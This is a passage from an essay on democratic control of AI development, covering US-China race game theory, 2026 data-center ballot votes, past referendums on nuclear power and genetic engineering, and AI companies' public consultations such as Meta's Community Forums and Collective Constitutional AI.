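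Fast detection can also act as a penalty. Suppose the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma are points per month and the countries plan to slow down together for ten months, which would give each of them 40 points. If A cheats from the start and B notices after one month and races too, A gets 5 + 9 × 2, or 23. If B needs eight months to notice, A gets 8 × 5 + 2 × 2, or 44, which is more than it would get by cooperating. A may also gain from cheating if it expects a permanent advantage before B can respond. For example, a country that thinks it is a month away from superintelligence may not care what its rival does afterwards.

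### Which game are they in?

Scholars disagree about whether the United States and China have an incentive to cooperate on AI. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and finds that the two countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) also describes a prisoner's dilemma, but specifically in military AI. Capri could be right, and so could Landemore and Tang, because a lead in weapons may be worth more to a government than a lead in chatbots.

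These models can't settle the question, because their results depend on the payoffs that their makers assume. *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, an article in a student journal, is mainly about this dependence. Beliefs about danger may matter most. Suppose a lone lead is worth 5 if all goes well, a catastrophe counts as −20, and slowing down together avoids catastrophe and is worth 4. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 5 − 25*p*, which is less than 4 when *p* is above 4%. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, as some AI researchers do, is then in a stag hunt, while someone who puts it at 1% is in a prisoner's dilemma. If only one country believes it is in a stag hunt, it should still expect the other to race.

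The most useful evidence would be how each side acts when it is confident that its rivals have slowed down. It would slow down too if the AI race is a stag hunt, but race ahead if it is a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has observed this situation yet, so the available evidence is weaker.

For AI companies, the evidence points somewhat toward a stag hunt, in which each company would slow down if it expected the others to do the same. Amodei and Altman both called for pacing within hours of each other, and Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to support an international slowdown. But such statements are easy to make. A company would give better evidence by committing to stop a valuable training run once its rivals had verifiably stopped theirs, and then keeping that commitment.

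The American government looks more like a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Hendrix reports that in September Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". If Trump means this literally, he values being first more than a shared slowdown. Yet Washington and Beijing have restarted official talks on AI risk, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Brookings quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants an agreement that places "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Washington would show more interest in a shared slowdown if it offered to accept the same limits and inspections it asked of Beijing. Beijing's reply would reveal as much about its own interest.

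### Making restraint hold

Tang takes the Montreal Protocol as a model for shared rules. Companies did little about the chemicals that damage the ozone layer until the 1987 treaty set a date for ending their use. Investors then pushed managers to switch. The precedent is encouraging, but the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so it didn't rely only on assurance that others would comply. It also didn't have to overcome a fear that the last country still making the chemicals would dominate the world.

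Tang also suggests a way to make restraint easier. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tools known to be safe, such as translation, should keep improving, and the computing power for the least understood systems should go to safe uses instead. Both countries would then lose less in a slowdown and have less reason to cheat.

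Verification is harder for AI than for refrigerants. Satellites can spot large data centers, but not what companies run in them. The Hugging Face incident shows how much access inspectors would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation at the company and could remove confidential information, though the investigators said their report noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Neither Beijing nor Washington would be likely to accept the word of the other country's companies on those terms. An assembly could make an inspection more believable only if the inspectors had seen enough evidence.

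A ballot question could ask whether American companies must slow down once inspectors confirm that Chinese companies are doing the same, rather than regardless of what others do. In a stag hunt, Beijing would then know that American companies would slow down if Chinese companies did, without Americans risking the worst outcome, which is slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the law would also need penalties for cheating. Either way, the drafters would have to name the inspectors whose confirmation triggers the slowdown, and that choice could matter as much as the vote.

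## What happened when technologies were put to a vote

No electorate has yet voted on whether a company may release an AI model. The closest evidence comes from votes on nuclear power, genetic engineering and the data centers where companies train and run their models. Voters supported the technology in some of these votes and opposed it in others, and politicians did not always follow the results.

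### Data centers on the 2026 ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). All six votes earlier in the year had also favored limits. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, for example, residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval before the city creates large tax districts, which cities use to subsidize development (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). In June, Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near Los Angeles, passed a permanent ban on data centers, the first in the state according to *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026).

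The November measures differed a good deal in what they did.

| Type of measure | Number | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio | Passed |
| Partial ban, for example on large sites only | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium (a temporary ban) | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Passed |
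| Zoning rules or financial guarantees | 3 | Ohio | Passed |
| Advisory question opposing data centers | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Advisory question supporting data centers | 7 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
| Permission for a particular site or project | 6 | Nevada, Ohio | Failed |
| Extra review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Failed |

The list is probably incomplete. It has four measures from Maine, but The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* reports that at least eight towns there passed bans, seven of them for 180 days. In North Berwick, 78% of voters approved a permanent ban.

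The results were one-sided, but their legal force was often limited. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters opposed data center development. Nine of the 41 questions were advisory, so they stopped nothing by themselves, and others only set conditions for future projects. Mahoney therefore overstates the results in writing that voters banned construction or halted planned facilities everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota.

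*Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tally, counts 28 measures on which a yes vote limited data centers and 13 on which a yes vote allowed or supported them. Voters approved 27 of the 28 and rejected all 13. Doubt can't explain these results, because voters who are in doubt tend to vote no. Voters evidently knew what a yes or no vote would do, and most of them had made up their minds.

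Under a standing threshold adopted in Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or need more than half a million gallons of water daily. Voters could also set a standing threshold for AI models. An engineer can read a development's size, power and water needs off the plans before construction starts, but no one can tell from a training plan how much a model will help someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

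### Two towns that sided with developers

Harwood, a town of fewer than a thousand people near Fargo, was the exception on November 3. A residents' group proposed that the city get an independent review of large industrial projects, hold at least one public hearing and publish written findings before approving them. The measure lost by 325 votes to 105. News reports described the result as a vote for data centers, though the measure was about the approval process. Turnout was about half of the town's population, including children.

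The group had formed because a company, Applied Digital, was building a data center in the town. The mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company in July 2025, and residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began, according to Michael Swartz, who led the campaign. "People deserve a say in projects of this scope," Swartz's wife, Amanda, says in Rogelberg (2026), *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*. Applied Digital told Rogelberg that it holds town halls and other meetings well beyond what the law requires.

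The measure would have affected only later projects, not that data center. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the mayor's objections that it would also have covered other businesses and would have cost a small city too much. The regional chamber of commerce and some residents paid for mailers against it. In Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), Swartz complains that somebody had rewritten the ballot summary to make the proposal sound more burdensome, and says he might have voted no if he had read only that summary. Even a resident who disliked the data center could have voted no out of worry about the city budget.

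On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, upheld two ordinances, approved by the city council in July, that allowed up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center project, as Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. Residents had collected enough signatures to force the vote. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, noted before the vote that it would not directly decide whether the data center was built. Construction was already under way, and opposition had begun only when the developers started clearing trees, according to Platt's earlier report, *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026). Rejecting the ordinances might have made the project more expensive, but it would not necessarily have stopped it.

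Including Clarksville's two measures, this year's count is 46 results against data centers and three in favor. Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a ban on large data centers on December 15.

### What these voters were judging

A data center can bring a town jobs, investment and tax revenue. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worried about the water, electricity and land it uses, the noise from its cooling systems and generators, and the strain on the local grid. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists local control as a concern. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that when he knocked on doors, people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers.

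People can have all these worries and still like AI. Suppose a data center would raise each local household's bills by $200 a year and make a chatbot slightly faster for a hundred million users. Residents who use the chatbot every day would still have good reason to vote no, because if the company built somewhere else, they would get the faster chatbot without paying the $200. Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers, and its residents can still use ChatGPT. By contrast, people who voted against a model would be giving up the product themselves.

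Companies can also offer a town something in return. Rogelberg reports that since the elections, AI companies such as OpenAI have been promising communities more benefits from new data centers. A developer could pay the $200 and perhaps win the next vote. No company could compensate everyone for a risk of catastrophe, so companies would have less room to bargain over a vote about such a risk.

For these reasons, the data center votes are weak evidence of how people would vote on an AI model. They are better evidence that people resent learning about a decision after others have made it, as the Swartzes did in Harwood. AI companies prepare their launches in secret, and many people might resent that too.

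A statewide vote would reveal more, because most voters would not live near a planned site. Ohio came closest to holding one. Campaigners there proposed a constitutional amendment against large data centers but failed to collect the required 413,487 signatures by July 1. They now hope to get it on the ballot in November 2027.

### Austria's finished nuclear plant

The closest parallel to a vote on a completed model is Austria's referendum of November 5, 1978, on its first nuclear power plant. The country had spent six years building the plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream from Vienna. The reactor was finished and its fuel had arrived. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Socialist, wanted to start it up, but the main opposition party would not share responsibility for the decision, so the government called a referendum. Voters had to decide whether a law permitting the plant to operate, which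 parliament had passed in July, should take effect.

The vote was 1,606,308 against and 1,576,839 in favor, or 50.5% to 49.5%, with a turnout of 64%. The plant never produced nuclear power. In December, parliament unanimously banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity, which went further than the referendum required. The owners kept the plant in working order until 1985, when a last attempt in parliament to lift the ban failed. The ban has been part of Austria's constitution since 1999.

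Kreisky had hinted at resigning if the plant lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. He stayed on after the defeat and won the next election, in May 1979, with 51% of the vote, so most Austrians evidently did not want him gone. But with a margin of under 30,000 votes, about 15,000 people who favored the plant but voted no to get rid of him would have been enough to change the outcome. A government that wants voters to judge an AI model should therefore not stake its own future on the result.

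The yes side would have won without the votes of Vorarlberg, the state farthest from Zwentendorf, where about 84% voted no. People there had already fought plans for a nuclear plant just across the Swiss border. Each Austrian voter had one vote, however near or far they lived from the plant. A national referendum on an AI model would also give each voter one vote.

It is hard to say whether Austrians chose well. Less than five months later, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made their caution look wise. But reactors of a similar design ran in West Germany for decades without a catastrophe. Austria meanwhile built a coal-fired power station near Zwentendorf, and coal causes far more deaths per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mainly through air pollution. Austrians weren't asked about coal, and voters who reject an AI model may likewise get an alternative that wasn't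 on the ballot, such as a foreign model with weaker safeguards.

Austria's vote resembles a vote on a finished AI model in that Austrians knew what they were voting on and rejected the plant despite the money already spent on it. But a reactor without fuel does nothing, while a company can keep using a rejected model internally. To prevent that, legislators would have to ban the model's use as well as its release.

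### Sweden's three ways to say yes to a phase-out

Sweden voted on nuclear power on March 23, 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. Six reactors were running, and six more were finished or under construction. Voters chose among three options, called lines, and turnout was 75.6%.

| Option | Main content | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Use at most 12 reactors, then phase out nuclear power as the need for electricity allows | 18.9% |
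| Line 2 | The same, plus energy saving and public ownership of major power plants | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Start no more reactors and close the six running ones within ten years | 38.7% |
| Blank ballot | | 3.3% |

None of the options let voters keep nuclear power for good. Those who wanted to keep it mostly had to settle for Line 1, whose text promised to end it. The parties had chosen the options, and Lines 1 and 2 had the same policy on reactors but were separate because the Social Democrats did not want to campaign beside the conservatives. No line won a majority. People could read the result as a vote to phase out nuclear power, since all three lines called for that, or as permission to double the number of reactors, since Lines 1 and 2, which allowed it, together got 58%.

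Parliament let the remaining six reactors start up and resolved that all 12 should close by 2010, a date that was not on the ballot. It dropped that deadline in 1997. One reactor closed in 1999 and another in 2005, both for political reasons. Four more closed between 2015 and 2020, mainly because they were no longer profitable, leaving the six that still run. Parliament voted in 2010 to allow new reactors as replacements, and in 2023 it removed the cap on the number of reactors.

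People often cite Sweden as a case of politicians ignoring a referendum. They could do so because the vote was advisory, but the text of Lines 1 and 2 also gave them an excuse. It tied the phase-out to the country's need for electricity to support jobs and welfare, so governments could always argue that the country still needed the reactors. A ballot text that told AI companies to slow down "as far as competition allows" would give politicians the same excuse.

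### Two Swiss votes on genetic engineering

On June 7, 1998, the Swiss voted on an initiative that would have banned genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. The drug industry campaigned hard against it, and scientists marched against it because the ban would have covered the modified mice they used in medical research. The government promised stricter rules instead. Turnout was 41%. About 67% voted no, and every canton rejected the initiative.

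Seven years later, opponents of genetic engineering proposed a narrower initiative. It would ban genetically modified plants and animals from Swiss farming for five years but leave research and medicine alone. The main farmers' association supported it. On November 27, 2005, 55.7% of voters and every canton approved it, with a turnout of 42%.

Support rose by 22 percentage points between the two votes. The narrower text was probably an important reason, since many Swiss people saw a use for genetic engineering in medicine but not in food. But the industry also had less to lose in 2005 and fought less hard, and European consumers had spent years arguing about modified food. The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that voters can distinguish between uses of a technology when they vote on each use separately. A vote on one use of AI, such as companion chatbots for children, might turn out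 very differently from a vote on frontier models in general.

The five-year moratorium is still in force after 21 years. A national research program on the benefits and risks of modified plants reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from the plants themselves, but that Swiss farmers would gain little from growing them. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, and has now done so five times, most recently until the end of 2030, without asking the voters again. Someone who voted for a temporary pause in 2005 may have got something close to a permanent ban. An expiry date on an AI moratorium would force legislators to reconsider it, but would not by itself give voters another say.

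### Comparing the votes

| Vote | Clarity of the question | Time to debate | Quality of information | Carried out? | Open to revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US data centers, 2026 | Mostly high, but low in Harwood | From a few months to over a year | Local effects easy to grasp, some plans secret | Too early to tell for most | Usually, by a new vote or when a moratorium ends |
| Austria, 1978 | High, but mixed up with Kreisky's future | About two years of national debate | Plant well understood, experts divided on the risk | Yes | Yes, but parliament kept the ban |
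| Sweden, 1980 | Low | About a year after the parties agreed to a vote | Extensive campaigns, long-term costs uncertain | Only in part | Yes, and parliament revised it repeatedly |
| Switzerland, 1998 | Fairly high, but three bans in one text | Nearly five years from handing in signatures | Official booklet, one-sided campaign spending | Nothing to carry out | Yes, by a new initiative |
| Switzerland, 2005 | High | About two years from handing in signatures | Official booklet, little Swiss field evidence | Yes | Yes, every few years by parliament |

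Politicians carried out the results of the Austrian vote and the second Swiss vote, which both concerned a specific act that officials could forbid, starting a reactor in one case and planting a crop in the other. In Sweden, politicians had to bring about a change over 30 years and many elections, and they kept changing their minds. A vote on whether a company may release a model resembles the Austrian vote, while a vote on the general pace of AI resembles the Swedish one. This pattern rests on only a few cases, and Switzerland's 2014 immigration vote shows that parliaments can also fail to carry out a fairly specific instruction.

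Voters in Europe had years to decide because the technology changed little in the meantime. The Zwentendorf plant was the same on the day of the vote as when Kreisky called it. If an initiative on AI took as long as the Swiss one of 1998, a vote held when Fable 5 came out would have been on a text that campaigners submitted before ChatGPT existed.

Having more time did not lead experts to agree. Before its referendum, the Austrian government organized public debates in which scientists argued for and against nuclear power. It hoped to reassure people, but the debates also showed them how much the experts disagreed. Something similar would probably happen with AI, where the disagreement is wider. That is no reason to hide the disagreement from voters, but a government that expects an information campaign to win the vote may be disappointed.

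Reversing a refusal costs less for an AI model than for a power plant. Zwentendorf's owners paid for seven years to maintain the plant so they could still start it. A company can store a model's weights on a few disks for almost nothing and release the model if voters change their minds, although rival models may be better by then. Approval is harder to reverse, especially if the company publishes the weights.

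### Do voters always refuse new technology?

Voters have supported new technologies in several public votes, although executives who oppose such votes may fear that voters would refuse anything new. The Swiss rejected broad limits on genetic engineering by two to one, and nearly half of Austria's voters wanted to start the country's nuclear reactor. Most Swedes chose an option that let six more reactors begin operating. In 1976, voters in seven American states rejected proposals to restrict nuclear power. Californians approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004 and voted against labels on genetically modified food in 2012.

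Voters seem more willing to accept a technology when they can see what they would gain from it, as with medical research, and more likely to reject it when the drawbacks would fall on their own town. If so, a frontier model that people expect to use every day might win more votes than a data center next door. But this explanation was formed after seeing the results, and someone who picked other votes might find a different one.

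The votes on record also overstate how often people would reject a technology, because people vote on one when many of them already object to it. Zwentendorf is famous because voters rejected it. Suppose companies propose data centers in 1,000 towns, residents strongly object in 100 of them, and only those 100 hold a vote. Nearly every vote will go against the data center, even though residents of the other 900 towns had no strong objection.

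This probably happened to some extent in 2026. Montminy cites a September count in which citizens' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot. Some disputes never reached the ballot. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters could not challenge tax incentives for a data center, according to Ballotpedia. In Mason, Michigan, opponents collected signatures against a data center ordinance that they considered too weak. The council avoided a vote by repealing the ordinance, though the mayor noted that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

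But selection can't be the whole explanation. Trapnell cites a statewide poll from October in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, so opposition was broad even where nobody had collected signatures.

A law that required a public vote on every frontier model would remove much of this bias, because harmless and popular models would also be on the ballot. Voters would then probably approve a larger share of models than of data centers. If citizens instead had to collect signatures to force a vote, they would mostly target models that already had many opponents, and a long run of rejections would reveal little about what people thought of other models.

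## Randomly selected panels and company consultations on AI

The main alternative to a mass vote is a randomly selected panel whose members study a question together before answering it. Unlike a petition drive, random selection also reaches people without strong opinions. Governments have convened such panels for decades, and since 2022 AI companies have used parts of the method to consult the public about their products.

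### From the lottery to the final vote

Suppose a government asks a citizens' assembly whether companies may publish the weights of models that are very good at finding software vulnerabilities. The assembly would typically go through six steps, though the details vary.

1. The government sets the question and the schedule, and announces what it will do with the answer.
2. The organizers write to 20,000 households picked at random, and perhaps 1,000 people volunteer. A second lottery picks 100 of them so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education, and sometimes in opinion, such as how worried people are about AI. Members are usually paid.
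3. Over several weekends, members hear evidence. An advisory board with people from both sides approves the briefing materials and the speakers, and members can usually ask for more witnesses.
4. Between the talks, members discuss the evidence at tables of about eight. A trained facilitator keeps talkative members from taking over, and the organizers reshuffle the tables so that factions don't form.
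5. Members draft recommendations, exchange drafts and ask lawyers or engineers whether the text would work. They may come up with an answer nobody had offered them, such as allowing publication only after programmers have had six months to repair the vulnerabilities.
6. Members vote on each recommendation, usually in secret, and publish the results along with the minority's reasons.

The second lottery corrects only for traits that the organizers measure. If 5% of households respond, the volunteers may trust the government more than other people do, and quotas for age and region won't fix that. Assemblies are also slow and expensive. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

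The organizers of a deliberative poll often survey a control group that doesn't deliberate, so they can measure the effect of deliberation much better than the organizers of an assembly can. But participants in the poll can only judge proposals that somebody else has written.

### Why members have a reason to study

Members of a small panel have much more reason to study the issue than voters in a mass election do, and they are paid to spend the weekend on it. On a panel of 101 people, if support is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%, each member has about a 7% chance of casting the deciding vote. If the right result is worth $1,000 to a member, studying is worth up to $70 to her, compared with a tenth of a cent in an electorate of ten million.

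Panels are less exposed to advertising too. Members hear both sides in the same room and can question them. A campaign that doesn't know who the members are would have to advertise to everyone to reach them. But a hundred people are easier to bribe or threaten than ten million, so organizers may need to keep members' names secret until after the vote. Even then, a company can lobby the advisory board that picks the panel's experts.

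A panel could also see evidence that voters can't. Its members could sign confidentiality agreements and read the data that Anthropic removed from METR's report on the speed of its research. They would still need experts to explain it, but wouldn't have to rely on the company's public version.

But a small panel's decision depends partly on luck. If 52% of the public would approve a model after studying it, a random panel of 101 people would still reject it about a third of the time. If 60% would approve it, the panel would reject it only about 2% of the time. So a panel is a poor way to settle a question when informed people are almost evenly split.

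Two objections to mass votes apply equally to panels, which also need someone to frame the question and someone who is obliged to carry out the answer.

### Two half-built reactors in South Korea

South Korea let a panel decide, through a deliberative poll, whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised in his 2017 campaign to stop work on them, but more than a quarter of the work was done when he took office. His government promised to respect the poll's result.

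The organizers surveyed the panel before giving it any information, again after presentations and study materials, and finally after a three-day session, according to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). At the start, 37% wanted to resume construction, 28% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. When the 471 people who completed the process had to choose, 59.5% voted to resume. Moon accepted the result and construction resumed.

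A small majority of the same panel wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, so the panel distinguished between two half-built reactors and energy policy in general. A government could give a panel the same power over the release of an AI model. The government would have to make the company wait for the decision, and the panel would have to meet much faster than assemblies usually do.

### Meta's Community Forums

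No AI company has given a panel that much power. Meta has consulted the public most often, through what it calls Community Forums. It tried the method in 2022 with 257 people in five countries, who discussed climate misinformation. That December it held a forum on bullying in virtual reality, with 6,488 participants in 32 countries by Meta's count.

The first forum on generative AI took place over a weekend in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed the design, but Meta chose the countries. Participants considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, with arguments for and against each. They met by video in small groups, where software managed the queue of speakers and prompted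 people who had said nothing. Panels of experts with competing views answered the groups' questions.

The polling company YouGov recruited these people from its volunteer panels instead of choosing them by lot from the whole population. Of the roughly 16,300 people it interviewed, a third were interested in taking part, and 39% of those it then invited did so. Weighting the results by age, sex and education helps, but it can't correct for every difference in opinion between volunteers and people who declined. In Germany, participants differed significantly from the control group on 13 proposals before the event, probably because of who turned up.

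The table gives some of the American results. The last column compares changes in average ratings, because the control group's opinions also moved during those weeks.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Significantly different from the control group's change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 44% | 34% | Yes |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | 67% | 78% | Yes |
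| Tell users in every reply that they are talking to a bot | 34% | 19% | Yes |
| Keep entertainment chatbots from answering questions outside their role | 43% | 58% | No |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 68% | 73% | No |

American participants' average rating of the first proposal fell by 0.97 on a ten-point scale, compared with about 0.37 in the control group, so the forum accounts for a drop of about 0.6. The control group is also needed to interpret the 15-percentage-point rise in support for the fourth proposal. Participants' average ratings rose only slightly more than the control group's, and many of the new supporters had probably first answered "don't know".

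Changes in participants' opinions differed significantly from the control group's on 4 of 36 measures in the United States, 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany and 11 in Spain. About two differences per country would be expected by chance, so a weekend of deliberation changed few American opinions. The deliberation still had some value because, as Chang and colleagues point out, participants who kept their opinions had considered all the counterarguments.

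Participants learned something, but not a lot. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as if they were facts, rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the United States, and by 7 in Brazil. Afterwards, only 37% of the Americans picked an accurate description of how chatbots work, so a panel on frontier models would need much more than a weekend.

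### What Meta did with the answers

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the forum influenced what the company's chatbots remember, how they notify users, and the choice of a more neutral default personality. Meta's earlier forum on virtual reality led to "mute assist", a tool that uses automatic speech detection in public virtual worlds. Outsiders can't tell how much of this Meta would have done anyway.

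Meta also reports an "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations as long as users are aware of it. Depending on the country, 74% to 84% of participants favored this. The strongest agreement, 78% to 88%, was for a stricter rule that also let users delete their history.

Meta's practice on romance differed greatly from the participants' advice. After deliberating, 73% to 78% of participants in each country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta rules document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations even with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. In its account of how it used the forum, Meta mentions vulnerable users but not the result on romance.

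A second forum on generative AI, in October 2024, had 887 participants in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They favored humanlike AI agents that respond to emotional cues. A year earlier, a majority had favored humanlike chatbots only in Spain, so a company's choice of countries can affect the advice it gets. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that, in response to criticism, Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the results and to let independent researchers study the data, and the lab planned calls to tell past participants what had resulted from their advice.

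### Six companies ask about agents

In November 2025 Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta in a forum on AI agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not take part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India deliberated, and that academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing them, for example from location or language.

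The forum drew on the Global Dialogues, a series of surveys that the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project runs with people around the world. In the sixth round, about eight in ten of more than 1,000 participants wanted agents to ask permission, the project reports in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* justifies such quick surveys on the grounds that companies are already releasing agents, so "decisions are de facto being made" while people debate.

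These consultations produced very similar answers. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* notes that people accept many uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed. This may reflect what the public wants, or it may reflect how the questions were designed, since many of the proposals came in two versions, one with the user's knowledge or consent and one without, and few people would choose not to be told. A notice or an approval button also costs companies much less than giving up a product.

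Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has since published the results of another Meta forum, in which 550 Americans and Indians discussed wearable AI devices, and planned a second multi-company forum for 2026. It has also held a deliberative poll about a law instead of a product. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered Colorado's rules for algorithms that help to decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Considering a law is closer to what voters do in a referendum, but 52 people are too few to represent a state, because even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

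### Writing rules for a model

Other projects let members of the public write rules instead of rating proposals. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow within the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the company limited the grants to the behavior of models and encouraged questions that needed more than a yes or no. Those terms excluded votes on whether to release a model.

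Konya and colleagues ran one of the funded projects. They wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each guideline took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved at least 1,500 Americans. First, a few hundred people read about the issue online, wrote down their views and voted on each other's answers. Since nobody could read every answer, software estimated the missing votes.

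The researchers then used bridging-based ranking to find answers with support across demographic groups. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with one answer, while 65% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans agree with another. If the parties are equally large, the first answer has more support overall, but the second ranks higher because its lowest support in either party is 60%, not 40%. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, turned the top answers into draft clauses. Experts and a second group of citizens improved the draft, and a third, larger group voted on it.

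Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the final guidelines, with at least 70% support in every demographic group. This support is high, but participants weren't choosing between rival texts, and the method selects for statements that few people object to. The facilitators also had a lot of power, because they chose by hand which of GPT-4's clauses to include and which experts to consult.

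Anthropic went further and trained a model on the public's rules. It normally trains its models with a constitution, a list of written principles. The model criticizes and rewrites its own answers to follow the principles, then learns to prefer the answers that fit them best. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on each other's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the statements with the broadest support into a public constitution. About half of its ideas were also in Anthropic's own constitution, but it put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

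Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The two models were equally good at language and math, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes this as a sign that alignment could become more democratic, and adds that the public can debate written principles more easily than the private choices of paid raters. The experiment shows that developers can use public input without making a model worse. Participation may not be what made the model fairer, though, since Anthropic's staff might have got the same result by writing a constitution with more about impartiality.

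Both companies later used a little of this work. Anthropic added a principle about people with disabilities, taken from the public's constitution, when it trained Claude 3 in 2024. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution that its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. Their judgments mostly agreed with OpenAI's rules, and the company changed some of the rules where they didn't.

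### What the public was allowed to decide

| Consultation | Participants | Subject | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | 6,488 in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality | "Mute assist" |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Principles for chatbots | Memory, notices, default personality |
| Konya and colleagues, 2023 | At least 1,500 Americans for each guideline | Guidelines on three sensitive subjects | A test of the method |
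| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | A model's principles | An experimental model, later one principle in Claude 3 |
| Meta, 2024 | 887 in five countries | Personalized and humanlike agents | General guidance |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 worldwide | Rules for model behavior | Some changes to the rules |
| Six companies, 2025 | 503 Americans and Indians | What agents may do | General guidance |

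None of these consultations let the public decide whether a company should build or release a model. They concerned how models should behave once built, and the sponsors decided what to do with the answers. They would all rank low on Democracy Levels, a proposed scale of how much of a decision an organization hands over.

Meta's published criteria help to explain this. Under these criteria, a topic suits a forum if it affects "an entire governance category, not just a single product". This rule makes sense because advice about principles stays useful when the product changes, and the company can return to it for later models. But the rule also prevents forums from considering any individual launch.

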